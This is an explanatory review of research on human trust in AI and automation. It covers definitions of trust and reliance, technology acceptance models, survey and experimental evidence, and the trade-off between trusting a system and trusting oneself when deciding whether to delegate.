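# Trust in AI Systems and the Decision to Delegate to Them

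## What trust, reliance and delegation mean

Researchers who study trust in AI come from psychology, management studies and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). They mainly ask why people accept or refuse the output of systems they cannot fully check, and how often those decisions are right. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this research grew quickly from the 1980s on, at first around military, aviation, banking and factory systems. Much of the vocabulary comes from that period, and researchers still use it inconsistently. As a result, the common claim that people must trust an AI system before they will use it can be true or false depending on what "trust" means.

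Suppose an analyst has to get through a ninety-page supply contract before a meeting, and her firm has an AI system that can produce a two-page summary. Trust is an attitude, such as her belief that the summary will probably include everything important. Reliance is a behaviour, such as pasting the summary into her briefing note without opening the contract. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and the people behind it, whatever the analyst thinks of them. It depends on how well the system summarises contracts of this kind and whether the company running it keeps client documents private. The three don't always go together. An analyst with serious doubts may use the summary anyway because the meeting starts in ten minutes, while a colleague who thinks well of the system may read the whole contract because she could lose her job over a missed clause.

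### Two definitions, and a model that joins them

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the source of the definition that automation researchers cite most, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Trust would not be at issue if the analyst knew for certain that the summary was complete, or if nothing depended on it.

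Lee and See place trust in a sequence taken from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, and other things can intervene between them. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

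The other standard definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which concerns colleagues, bosses and subordinates, defines trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness comes from an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The definition puts trust one link further along the chain, at the intention. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust, the willingness to take a risk, from actually taking it. They also point out that people can cooperate without trust, for instance when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

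The analyst who thinks highly of the summary but reads the contract anyway trusts the system by Lee and See's definition, but not by Mayer and colleagues' definition, at least for this contract. Two researchers could therefore study her and report opposite findings without either being wrong.

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) offers a way to join the two. In its example, a driver says she trusts her car's navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, then stays on her usual road. In the paper's model, she weighs perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk. Perceived trustworthiness is the attitude, meaning how well she expects to do if she follows the system. "Perceived risk" is a little misleading as a term, because it covers everything she expects to gain or lose if she does *not* follow the system. If the first looks better than the second, she forms the intention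 to follow the advice, and the paper calls that intention trust.

A person can judge a system accurately and still make the wrong choice about using it. For example, a driver with little confidence in her own sense of the roads may follow an out-of-date navigation system when she should not, even though traffic is normal, she has plenty of time and she judges the system quite accurately. A driver may also refuse good advice. Suppose an accident has blocked every lane and an up-to-date system tells her to take the next exit. She should take it, but if she recently got through heavy traffic quickly and once had a bad experience with the system, she may expect to do better by staying put.

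The model distinguishes the two ideas but swaps their labels. Keeping Lee and See's terms is simpler. "Trust" is the attitude, "intention" is the plan, and "reliance" is what the person then does.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022; XAI is short for explainable AI) also describes a philosophical objection, going back to Annette Baier, to using the word "trust" for machines at all. Trust makes a person vulnerable to betrayal, and an object cannot intend to betray anyone, so people can only rely on objects. The argument has some force against Mayer and colleagues' definition, which limits trust to a trustee that seems to act of its own will. It has less force against Lee and See's, which requires only an expectation of help. A person who uses a commercial AI system also deals with the company behind it, which can let her down on purpose. *The Architecture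 of AI-Trust* (Banczyk and Dibbern, 2026), a review of 57 studies, found that researchers variously treat the thing people trust as a human-like partner, a technology or the provider.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which a person can base trust. *Performance* is what the system does, including its reliability, predictability and record on the task. *Process is* how it works and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the current use is one they intended. The analyst has performance information if she has compared thirty earlier summaries with their contracts. She has process information if she knows that the system reads the annexes as well as the main text. She has purpose information if she knows that the vendor built it for contracts, not news articles.

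People also infer one ground for trust from another. Someone who has seen a system do well assumes that its method is sound, and someone who knows what it was designed for guesses how it will perform. Process is a weak ground for trusting a large language model because even its developers only partly understand how it works, so users must rely on its performance and purpose. Lee and See add, based on research on personal relationships, that trust in someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on a good record.

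A second common way to divide trust is by its source. *Dispositional* trust is the tendency a person brings to any system. *Situational* trust depends on circumstances such as workload and risk. Pearson (2016) set out to test the effects of these two separately from disposition. *Learned* trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system, first from its reputation and then from experience. Lee and See hold that disposition matters most when the situation is ambiguous and matters less as the person gathers evidence.

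A recent survey gives this idea limited support. Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026), in *Trust in AI Revisited*, asked 97 employees of a large Swiss bank about ChatGPT and compared their answers with those of 105 students in an earlier study. Among the students, perceived performance was the strongest predictor of trust, with a standardised coefficient of 0.38. This means that students who rated performance one standard deviation higher were, on average, 0.38 standard deviations higher in trust, with the other predictors equal. Among the bank staff, the coefficient for performance was 0.22 and not statistically significant, but purpose (0.30) and the general propensity to trust (0.34) did predict trust. Process was not significant in either group.

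Karg and colleagues suggest that because the bank does not use ChatGPT for its work, its staff had seen less of what the system can do and relied instead on disposition and purpose. This explanation fits the theory, but the confidence interval for the bank coefficient runs from −0.03 to 0.48, which includes the students' 0.38, so the two groups may not differ. The statistical model also fitted the bank data poorly.

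*Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis by Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021), pooled data from 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. It grouped possible predictors of trust into characteristics of the person, the system and the setting, and found that all three categories predict trust.

- **The person.** Lonely people tend to trust AI less and people who like innovation tend to trust it more, according to the summary of these results that Li and colleagues give.
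- **The system.** Reliability predicts trust, and so does anthropomorphism, the degree to which a system seems human.
- **The setting.** Culture is one example: Li and colleagues, again citing the meta-analysis, report more trust in AI where people are keener to avoid uncertainty.

Kaplan and colleagues note that some of the predictors have no bearing on how well the AI performs. A friendly voice can raise trust in a bad system as easily as in a good one. In *Trust in AI* (2021), a talk on the meta-analysis, co-author Hancock said the model could increase trust "even in malevolent systems". He also called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare", with the setting and human-AI teamwork among the least studied parts.

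The meta-analysis predates ChatGPT, although newer work finds a similar mix of influences. *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making* (2026), a survey of young people in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, links trust positively to perceived usefulness, knowledge of AI, confidence in institutions and the views of other people, and negatively to perceived risk. A more important limit is that the meta-analysis included only articles that treated trust as the outcome. Its results therefore show what is associated with trust, but not whether trust leads people to use AI.

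### Consulting, delegating and coming back

Reliance includes both consulting a system and delegating to it. If the analyst reads the summary alongside the contract and makes up her own mind about the risky clauses, she is consulting the system. If she uses the summary instead of reading the contract herself, she is delegating. The software and its output may be the same in both cases, but a different party makes the judgement. Delegating saves her the time of reading the contract but removes most of her chance to catch a mistake.

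Whether someone delegates to an AI system or only consults it depends on how they use its output, not on the kind of software. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of AI acceptance covering more than 119,000 people, separates AI as a tool from AI as an agent that can decide and act partly on its own. Agents do encourage delegation, but an analyst who pastes in an unread summary has delegated to a tool, and a manager who asks an agent for a plan and then rewrites it has only consulted the agent. Job descriptions are a poor guide too. If a firm requires a human to approve every summary and that person approves them all unread, the firm has still delegated the work to the AI. There are many degrees between consulting and delegating, and Lee and See warn that treating reliance as a simple yes or no is a simplification made for convenience.

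Adoption begins with a first trial and lasts only if the person keeps using the system. The analyst can first try it on an old contract she already knows, with nothing at stake. She has no experience of the system yet, so any trust she has must come from her disposition and from what she has heard. By the fiftieth contract, she can base her trust on how it has performed. If a survey taken on a single day finds that the heaviest users trust the system most, researchers cannot tell from that survey alone whether trust led them to use it or use led them to trust it.

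### How researchers measure these things

Researchers measure the attitude of trust with questionnaires. These may include a direct question, such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?", or several statements that people rate for agreement, such as "The algorithm helps me achieve my goals". A widely used scale for automated systems has twelve items, which researchers combine into one score. Single questions are quicker, but *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of measurement methods, warns that they are usually less reliable and reduce a complex attitude to one answer. Some laboratories also record bodily signals. Li and colleagues cite evidence that skin conductance, a sign of arousal, falls as trust in a system rises.

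Behaviour needs other measures, and the choice of measure can change the result substantially. Suppose the analyst marks 100 clauses as risky or safe, then sees the system's label for each, then gives a final answer. Her first answers match the system's labels on 70 clauses, and she changes her answer on 12 of the other 30.

| Measure | What it counts | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the system's | 82 of 100, or 82% |
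| Switch rate | Disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer | 12 of 30, or 40% |

An analyst who ignored the system would still have agreed with it 70% of the time, because the two often reach the same verdict independently. The switch rate excludes this coincidental agreement, but it requires her to answer before seeing the system's verdict, which people at work seldom do.

For numerical estimates there is a finer version called weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance she could have moved:

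weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If she first puts the penalty for late delivery at $40,000, the system's figure is $60,000 and she settles on $55,000, she has moved $15,000 of the $20,000 between the two figures, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully.

All of these measures capture consultation, since the person sees the advice and then makes the final decision. To measure delegation, an experimenter has to let people choose whether to hand over the task, ideally before they see the system's answer, and count how often they do.

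Many papers call any of these measures "trust". Scharowski and colleagues give two examples. Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a machine, and defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Explanations increased that share. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that explanations made no difference. Lai and Tan measured behaviour and Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude, so their results need not contradict each other. Questionnaires and behaviour often disagree even within a single study, so readers need to know which was measured to interpret a claim that something "increases trust in AI".

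Researchers and practitioners hold four main views of how trust affects people's decisions to adopt AI systems and delegate to them. The first is that people will not adopt a system until they trust it. The second is that people weigh their trust in the system against their confidence in themselves, and delegate when they expect the system to do better. The third is that people can and do delegate without trust if something else limits what they could lose. The fourth is that the level of trust matters less than whether it matches what the system can do.

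## The view that people adopt a system only once they trust it

The claim that trust has to come first draws most of its support from technology-acceptance research, a branch of information-systems studies. This research began as an attempt to explain why, by the 1980s, many managers and professionals were refusing to use computer systems their firms had bought. It led to the argument that people who have a choice use a system only if they intend to, and intend to only if they expect to gain from it. On this view, when people cannot check the system's output or control what its owner does with their data, what they expect to gain depends on how much they trust the system. Those who don't trust it therefore never form the intention to use it, and so never start.

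Researchers have tested for nearly forty years whether people who expect to gain from a system intend to use it, and whether those who intend to use it do so. They added trust later and still disagree about where it belongs in this sequence.

### From usefulness to use

In *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Davis (1985) proposed the technology acceptance model to explain how a computer system's features affect people's acceptance of it. The model adapts the theory of reasoned action, a social psychology theory whose sequence from belief to behaviour Lee and See later applied to trust.

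The analyst with the contract summaries begins with two beliefs about the system. Perceived usefulness is her belief that it would improve her performance at work, and perceived ease of use is her belief that using it would take little effort. Perceived ease adds to perceived usefulness, because a system that takes an hour to set up saves her less time. Both beliefs shape her attitude, meaning how good an idea she thinks it is to use the system. Her attitude shapes her intention to use it, and that intention leads to use. Perceived usefulness also affects her intention directly, since she may plan to use a system she dislikes if it gets the work done.

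*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) tested questionnaires on whether people find a system useful and easy to use. Perceived ease of use had a correlation of 0.45 with current use in one study and 0.59 with future use in another (1 is a perfect correlation). Perceived usefulness correlated more strongly with use in both studies. Further analysis suggested that ease of use may matter mainly because easier systems seem more useful.

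*User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) tested the longer version of the model, which includes attitude and intention. At the end of 14 weeks, perceived usefulness explained more than half of the differences in people's intentions. Ease of use had a small effect that faded with time, and other people's opinions had none. Attitude accounted for only part of the effect of usefulness and ease of use, and Davis's shorter version of the model leaves it out. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, then one of the model's earliest tests gave a reason to doubt that people must form that attitude before a system's usefulness leads them to use it.

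In *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) compared eight of the field's competing models, using data collected from four organisations at three points over six months. The models explained between 17% and 53% of the differences in people's intentions. Their combined model, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, explained 69%. It keeps usefulness and ease of use under new names (performance expectancy and effort expectancy) and adds social influence, the belief that people who matter to the user think she should use the system. It also adds facilitating conditions, such as training and technical help, which affect use directly, so it can describe an analyst who fully intends to use the summaries but whose firm has not bought her a licence. The theory has no variable for trust, though it does include age, gender, experience and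 whether use is voluntary, which alter the strength of the links.

The basic chain still appears in surveys about current AI. *Digital Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (2026) surveyed 1,001 active users and found every link statistically significant, from ease of use to usefulness, then to attitude, and then to intention to use. Mental load, the strain of dealing with long or unclear output, was associated with lower perceived usefulness.

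### How trust entered the model

Online shopping gave researchers a reason to add trust to the technology acceptance model (TAM). A shop's website is a tool that can be useful and easy to use, but it also represents a company that could misuse a customer's card number or never send the goods. In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) combined trust, usefulness and ease of use in one model. They gave 400 business students a questionnaire about the last online vendor they had bought from, and analysed 213 responses from those who had bought books or CDs. They chose cheap, simple goods because they reasoned that if trust mattered for these, it should matter more for riskier purchases.

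The measure of trust covered beliefs about the vendor's honesty, goodwill, ability and predictability. The measure of intention was whether people said they would give the vendor their card number and the information it needed to serve them. Usefulness predicted intention with a coefficient of 0.40, and trust predicted it with a coefficient of 0.26. Trust also predicted usefulness, since even an excellent website is of little use if the goods never arrive.

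The best evidence for the idea that trust comes first is in a second paper, by Gefen, Karahanna and Straub. *Inexperience and experience with online stores* compared repeat customers with potential ones. Trust influenced what both groups planned to do, but usefulness influenced only the repeat customers. The paper describes an apparent "trust-barrier" that a store has to get potential customers past before its usefulness matters to them.

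How far this applies to AI depends on what people are trusting. In the study of repeat buyers, Gefen and colleagues excluded trust in technology because they reasoned that a technology can be capable and reliable but has no integrity or goodwill. Their result therefore applies more naturally to trust in the company that runs an AI system and stores its users' documents than to the analyst's trust that a summary is complete. The analyst can also try the system on an old contract without risk, whereas a first purchase from an unknown store puts money at risk.

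Many AI researchers have nonetheless adopted the idea. *How Do Consumers Trust and Accept AI Agents?* argues that even the classic acceptance model needs trust as a predictor, because studies consistently find that people who trust AI more are more willing to use it. Sun and Alkwaldi (2026), in *Toward a New Model of GenAI Acceptance*, propose adding trust and worries about reliability, ethics and law, because generative AI can invent facts and older models may not fully explain its adoption.

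They disagree about how trust affects adoption. Suppose the analyst doubts the summaries. She has to check each one against the contract, so the system saves her little time. Her distrust makes her less likely to adopt the system because it makes the system less useful to her. Gefen and colleagues include this path. *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 30 studies covering more than 14,000 people in 16 countries, similarly treats credibility as a cause of perceived usefulness and ease of use.

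The order could also be reversed. She may notice that the summaries save her hours, come to trust the system for that reason, and then decide to keep it. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) likewise places trust between usefulness and intention.

Or she may have no doubts about the summaries but worry that confidential terms will leak. Trust in the provider then matters because it lowers the risk she sees. Pavlou (2003), in *Consumer Acceptance of Electronic Commerce*, added both trust and perceived risk to the acceptance model. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, instead treats trust as a separate influence alongside perceived benefits, on the grounds that someone who confides in a chatbot cares about whether it is safe to do so as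 well as whether the advice helps.

If people come to trust a system because it has been useful to them, a provider gains little by reassuring those who have not yet tried it. But if doubt makes the system seem useless, reassurance might be the best place to start.

### What a path coefficient measures

In all these models, arrows join the variables, and each arrow has a number called a path coefficient. These coefficients are standardised and can be read like the ones Karg and colleagues reported for trust in ChatGPT. For example, the 0.40 from usefulness to intention measures how strongly the two are linked when trust and ease of use are held equal.

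Researchers usually fit such a model in two stages. First, they check the questionnaire, which measures each variable with several statements. Answers to the trust statements should correlate more strongly with each other than with answers about usefulness. Gefen and colleagues dropped several statements that failed this kind of check. Then the researchers draw arrows between the variables, and software searches for the coefficients that best reproduce the correlations in the answers.

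The figures in Gefen and colleagues' study show how this works. Trust and intention correlated at 0.62, yet the direct path between them is only 0.26. People who trusted a vendor also tended to find its site useful, with a correlation of 0.57, and usefulness has its own path of 0.40 to intention. That route accounts for 0.57 × 0.40, or about 0.23. The remaining 0.13 comes in the same way through ease of use:

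0.62 ≈ 0.26 (direct) + 0.23 (through usefulness) + 0.13 (through ease of use)

The software splits up the correlation according to the arrows the researchers have drawn, but a correlation has no direction. If someone drew an arrow from intention to trust instead, the software would produce a coefficient for that too, and often the model would fit the data just as well.

### Pooled results for generative AI

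The meta-analysis *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (July 2026) shows how well the older part of the theory holds up for current systems. It covers studies published in 2026 that fitted path models to surveys about generative AI at universities. Of 151 records, 119 met its criteria. It pooled six relationships, each using data from 11 to 20 studies and at most 10,819 people.

| Relationship | Pooled coefficient | Chinese samples | Other samples |
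|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness to intention | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Ease of use to intention | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Social influence to intention | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Attitude to intention | 0.58 | – | – |
| Intention to use | 0.52 | – | – |

The averages are much as the earlier models would predict, but the results differ widely between studies. I-squared, the estimated share of this variation that reflects real differences rather than chance, ranged from 80% to 99%. The meta-analysis also calculated prediction intervals, the ranges in which the result of a new study in a new setting would probably fall. For four of the six relationships, that range included zero. A university therefore could not rely on the average to forecast its own students' behaviour, or even count on finding a relationship.

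None of the five relationships in the table involves trust, and trust is not among the variables in *Understanding factors influencing AI adoption in education*, which pooled 17 studies of the classic chain. *Faculty Acceptance of Generative AI in Higher Education* (Alotaibi, 2026) found a correlation of 0.26 between perceived usefulness and intention among teaching staff, again with large differences between studies. This evidence supports the idea that people plan to use what they find useful, but it cannot support the claim that they must trust it first.

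The size of an effect along a chain is the product of the chain's coefficients. The effect of usefulness on use, by way of intention, is therefore 0.33 × 0.52, or about 0.17. On this estimate, a student who rates an AI system's usefulness one standard deviation above average would be 0.17 standard deviations above average in use. That would put her at roughly the 57th percentile, a modest shift given how far her opinion is from the average.

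The estimate is rough. The two coefficients come from different sets of studies, and when results vary this much, the product of two averages may not describe any actual group of students. The estimate also leaves out any effect that usefulness has by improving attitudes, which would make the true total larger. But coefficients from a single questionnaire tend to be too high.

Samaniego Cho and colleagues offer the most direct pooled support for the role of trust. In their meta-analytic model of 40 studies, perceived usefulness affected acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes, which predicted the intention to use AI. Because attitudes share this role with trust, the finding may be close to the acceptance model of the 1980s, in which attitude alone linked belief to intention. The finding also concerns what people plan to do rather than what they actually do. And because the model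 places usefulness before trust, it fits poorly with the idea that people must trust a system before its usefulness counts.

### Whether trust came first

The word "only" in the claim is hard to justify with path coefficients of any size. A coefficient of 0.26 means that intention tends to rise with trust, which can be true even if many people with little trust go ahead anyway. In Gefen and colleagues' study of repeat buyers, the average trust score was 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. Everyone in the sample had already bought from the vendor they were rating. Many must have bought without much trust, unless they had lost it since.

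Many of these studies also recruit only people who have already adopted the technology. *Digital Adoption of Generative AI Tools* and *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* both surveyed active users. Such samples can show which users trust a system more, but not whether a lack of trust stopped other people from adopting it. *Inexperience and experience with online stores* is valuable because it compares existing customers with potential ones, although it still measured only intentions.

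It is hard to tell from a one-time survey whether trust or use came first. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) analyzed answers from 1,254 students, teachers and administrative staff in both directions. With use as the outcome, trust had a coefficient of 0.11 and perceived usefulness 0.32. With trust as the outcome, use had a coefficient of 0.11 and usefulness 0.40. Usefulness was linked to both trust and use much more strongly than they were to each other. The paper makes no claim about which caused which. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a smaller survey, treated trust as the outcome and found that students who used ChatGPT more frequently also trusted it more. Another researcher could have reported the same answers as evidence that trust increases use.

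Researchers in this tradition know about the problem. Gefen and colleagues write that a survey like theirs can support causal claims only through theory, and their theory is that trust makes it easier to deal with a company whose behaviour one cannot monitor. It is equally plausible that people come to trust a system after learning from experience that it works. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* defends measuring trust once because most acceptance studies do so and because its aim is to find out which features of a system predict trust among active users. A single survey suits that aim, but the paper also hypothesises that trust increases actual use, and the order of events matters for testing that hypothesis.

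The field's founding studies did follow people over time. Davis and colleagues measured intentions over 14 weeks, and Venkatesh and colleagues returned to their four organisations over six months. These studies support the links between usefulness, intention and use, but they did not test trust.

Putting all the questions in one questionnaire creates another problem. Someone in a generous mood may give high marks to everything, which makes all the answers correlate. The statements can also overlap. *From "usefulness" to "dependence"* (Zhang, 2026), a study of Chinese students, includes a trust statement about AI providing "high-quality information and answers" and a usefulness statement about getting "information and answers" efficiently. A student could hardly agree with the second and reject the first.

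Zhang answered with the standard statistical check, testing whether a single underlying factor could account for the answers to all 35 questions. That factor explained 25.7% of the variation, below the conventional limit of 40%, and a stricter test put the share of a general factor at 7.3%. These results make it unlikely that the questionnaire format produced the whole pattern, but they do not rule out that it contributed to a particular correlation, such as the 0.35 between trust and the intention to continue using AI.

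Sometimes the concepts themselves overlap. Gefen and colleagues point out that Mayer and colleagues define trust as the willingness to depend on someone, which Gefen's group calls intended behaviour. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, a customer who is willing to give a store her card number already trusts it. If researchers defined trust this way, the finding that trust leads to intention would be true almost by definition.

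Evidence for the last step, from intention to use, often comes from people's reports of their own behaviour. According to *Technology Acceptance Model*, Davis's original measures asked people how much they currently used a system and how much they expected to use it. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* tried to improve on this in the 1990s by recording actual use of an email system. Research on delegation to AI has the same problem. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) notes that trust regularly predicts delegation in earlier research, but that much of this research asks people what they would prefer, often in hypothetical situations, and that they may choose differently during a real task.

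### Studies over time and experiments

Zhang's study is one of the few to track trust in generative AI over a long period. Zhang surveyed the same 524 students at three universities four times between June 2024 and December 2025. Students who trusted AI more at the start were more likely to say 18 months later that they would keep using it, with a coefficient of 0.40. Early trust accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in students' later intention to keep using AI.

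This is better evidence than a single survey because Zhang measured trust before intention. But the analysis did not control for students' initial intentions, although Zhang had asked about them. A student who was keen on AI in June 2024 probably trusted it then and probably still planned to use it in December 2025. Her enthusiasm could explain both answers without trust having any effect. Zhang acknowledges this and describes the result as an overall association, not an effect of trust on changes in intention. All the students had used generative AI before the study began, so the study cannot show what made them start.

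The data also warrant caution. The study used a convenience sample of students, about 81% of them women and nearly all in the humanities and social sciences. Zhang reports that all 524 students completed every wave, which would be remarkable for an 18-month survey. By comparison, Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes an American panel that fell from 1,007 people to 434 over six waves.

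Ehrhardt's panel is better suited to the question. Ehrhardt surveyed people about their favourite AI system roughly every two months from late 2024 to mid-2025. The analysis compares each person's trust with that same person's average, so lasting differences between people, such as a general liking for new technology, cannot produce any result. It tests whether a rise in someone's trust comes before a greater willingness to delegate, and whether that willingness comes before handing over more tasks. Ehrhardt set out these tests in advance, and the conference abstract describes them without giving results.

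In *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed American employees three times to study how different kinds of trust affect one another. Trust based on weighing benefits and drawbacks led to trust based on beliefs about the system's qualities, which led to emotional trust. The effects also ran in the opposite direction. The study did not test adoption, but its results make it harder to see trust as a single step that people complete before they start using a system.

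Experiments can settle the order of events because the researcher decides what happens first. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), some participants did an opening set of easy or difficult tasks with AI, while others worked alone. The researchers then recorded whether people prompted the AI on later tasks. Participants who had started with AI, on either easy or difficult tasks, used it more afterwards than a control group did and were less likely to think they would finish faster by themselves. This does not rule out an effect of trust, but it shows that people can start using AI more without anyone first persuading them that it is reliable.

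Experience does not always build trust, either. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared chatting with a friendly AI for five days with keeping a journal. Average trust was almost identical, at 3.30 after the chats and 3.25 after the journal, although the chats did leave people seeing the technology as more empathetic. Friendly conversation gives a person little information about whether a system gets things right, so Lee and See's account of performance would roughly predict this result.

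Neither experiment changed people's trust to see whether they would then adopt a system. To test the claim directly, researchers would need to take people who have never used a system, give some of them good reason to trust it and others good reason to doubt it, and count how many in each group start using it and are still using it months later.

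## The view that people delegate when they expect the system to do better than they would

An analyst may think highly of the contract summaries her firm's AI system writes and still read every contract, because she trusts her own reading more. A colleague who rates the summaries just as highly may rely on them without reading the contracts, because he knows that he skims. They trust the system equally, so trust cannot explain why only he delegates.

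Researchers who studied factory automation in the 1980s and 1990s came to think that an operator hands over control when her trust in the system exceeds her self-confidence, meaning her belief in her own ability to do the task without it. She takes control back when her self-confidence is higher. On this account, people don't need any particular level of trust to delegate, so someone who has little trust in a system will still use it if she trusts herself even less.

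### Operators of a simulated plant

The account grew out of work by Bonnie Muir, who proposed that models of trust between people could also describe trust in machines. She and Neville Moray tested the proposal in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Participants supervised a simulated industrial process and chose whether to leave parts of it to automation or run them by hand. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Trust correlated strongly with use, and participants who distrusted the automation preferred to do the job themselves.

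That correlation leaves out how good the operators thought they were at the job. Lee (1992) included this in a doctoral thesis supervised by Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. The thesis describes four experiments with a simulated plant for pasteurisation, the heating of liquids to kill germs. Operators decided how much to use each of the plant's three automatic controllers. Lee recorded how they divided the work, collected their ratings of trust in the controllers and confidence in manual control, and introduced faults to see how all of this changed.

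Faults affected trust gradually, over several trials. Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that trust and self-confidence together predicted how operators in the second experiment divided the work. Lee fitted a time-series model, which predicts behaviour in one trial partly from earlier trials. The model included trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator, and it accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers.

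Trust and self-confidence only partly explain these high figures. People tend to keep doing what they were just doing, which makes their choices easier for a time-series model to predict. Some people also simply like automation. In Lee's third experiment, which repeated the result with different faults, the personal biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation.

Lee and Moray also found that trust in a controller was independent of self-confidence. The comparison account depends on this, because if the operators who trusted the controllers least were always the ones who trusted themselves most, one rating would have predicted their behaviour as well as two.

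Small differences in either rating could have large effects, because operators tended to settle into fully automatic or fully manual control. An operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how well the automatic controller would have run it, so she gets no evidence that might change her mind. An operator who leaves the controller on sees it work and may come to trust it more. Two people who start with nearly the same opinion can therefore end up with very different ones.

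Other studies from the 1990s show the effect of self-confidence. Kantowitz and colleagues tested a car navigation aid and found that its errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way. Liu, Fuld and Wickens gave people automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, but people still had more confidence in themselves. People can therefore misjudge how they compare with a system even when both perform equally well.

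Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the account again in three experiments. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse, and the more their trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used it. Making the task harder did not change their self-confidence, so the account gave no reason to expect a change in use, and there was none. In the other two experiments, participants looked for hostile ships, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In the last experiment, changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence influenced use, and so did the workload people felt. The effect of workload suggests that people consider how much trouble a task is as well as whether they or the automation would do it better.

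### Accuracy, value and effort

A simple decision rule combines these considerations. It comes from expected-value reasoning, in which a person multiplies what a good result is worth by the chance of getting it, and then subtracts the cost. She should delegate when:

(system accuracy × value) − cost of using the system > (own accuracy × value) − cost of own effort

Suppose a correct verdict on a contract clause is worth 100 to the analyst and a wrong one nothing. She gets 85% of clauses right, using time and effort she values at 20 per clause. The system gets 75% right, and using it takes time and effort she values at 2.

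| | Accuracy | Cost | Net value if a right answer is worth 100 | Net value if a right answer is worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 85% | 20 | 65 | 150 |
| System | 75% | 2 | 73 | 148 |

If a clause is worth 100, she should delegate it to a system that she knows is less accurate than she is. Delegating lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 10, but saves her 18 in effort. The loss exceeds the saving when the clause is worth more than 180, so she should do the work herself for a clause worth 200.

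The same thing happens if mistakes do damage. If a right answer is still worth 100 but a wrong one loses her 100, her own work is worth 85 − 15 − 20 = 50 and the system's is worth 75 − 25 − 2 = 48. This may be why a person will let a system draft a routine email but not a resignation letter, even though their opinion of its writing is the same in both cases.

Comparing trust with self-confidence is a special case of this rule, in which both options have the same drawbacks apart from errors. The comparison also treats trust narrowly, as an estimate of how often the system is right, so an analyst who worries that the vendor will leak her documents has to count that risk as a drawback of using the system.

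Researchers have used the same kind of rule to explain other ways people pass mental work to tools. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) models the choice between remembering something and setting a reminder. Memory has limited capacity, so each item a person holds in mind leaves less room for others. Setting a reminder takes a little physical effort but almost no memory capacity. In the model, people weigh the capacity and effort each option takes against the value of remembering. Simulations based on the model reproduce many experimental findings.

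*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to work. In its formal model, a rational worker chooses how likely she is to delegate a task, and how carefully to check the result, by weighing the chance of success against the effort required. Access to AI never makes this worker worse off, because she can always ignore it, but it can hurt an employer that cares only about results. In the example above, the analyst gains 8 by delegating, while the share of clauses the firm gets right falls from 85% to 75%.

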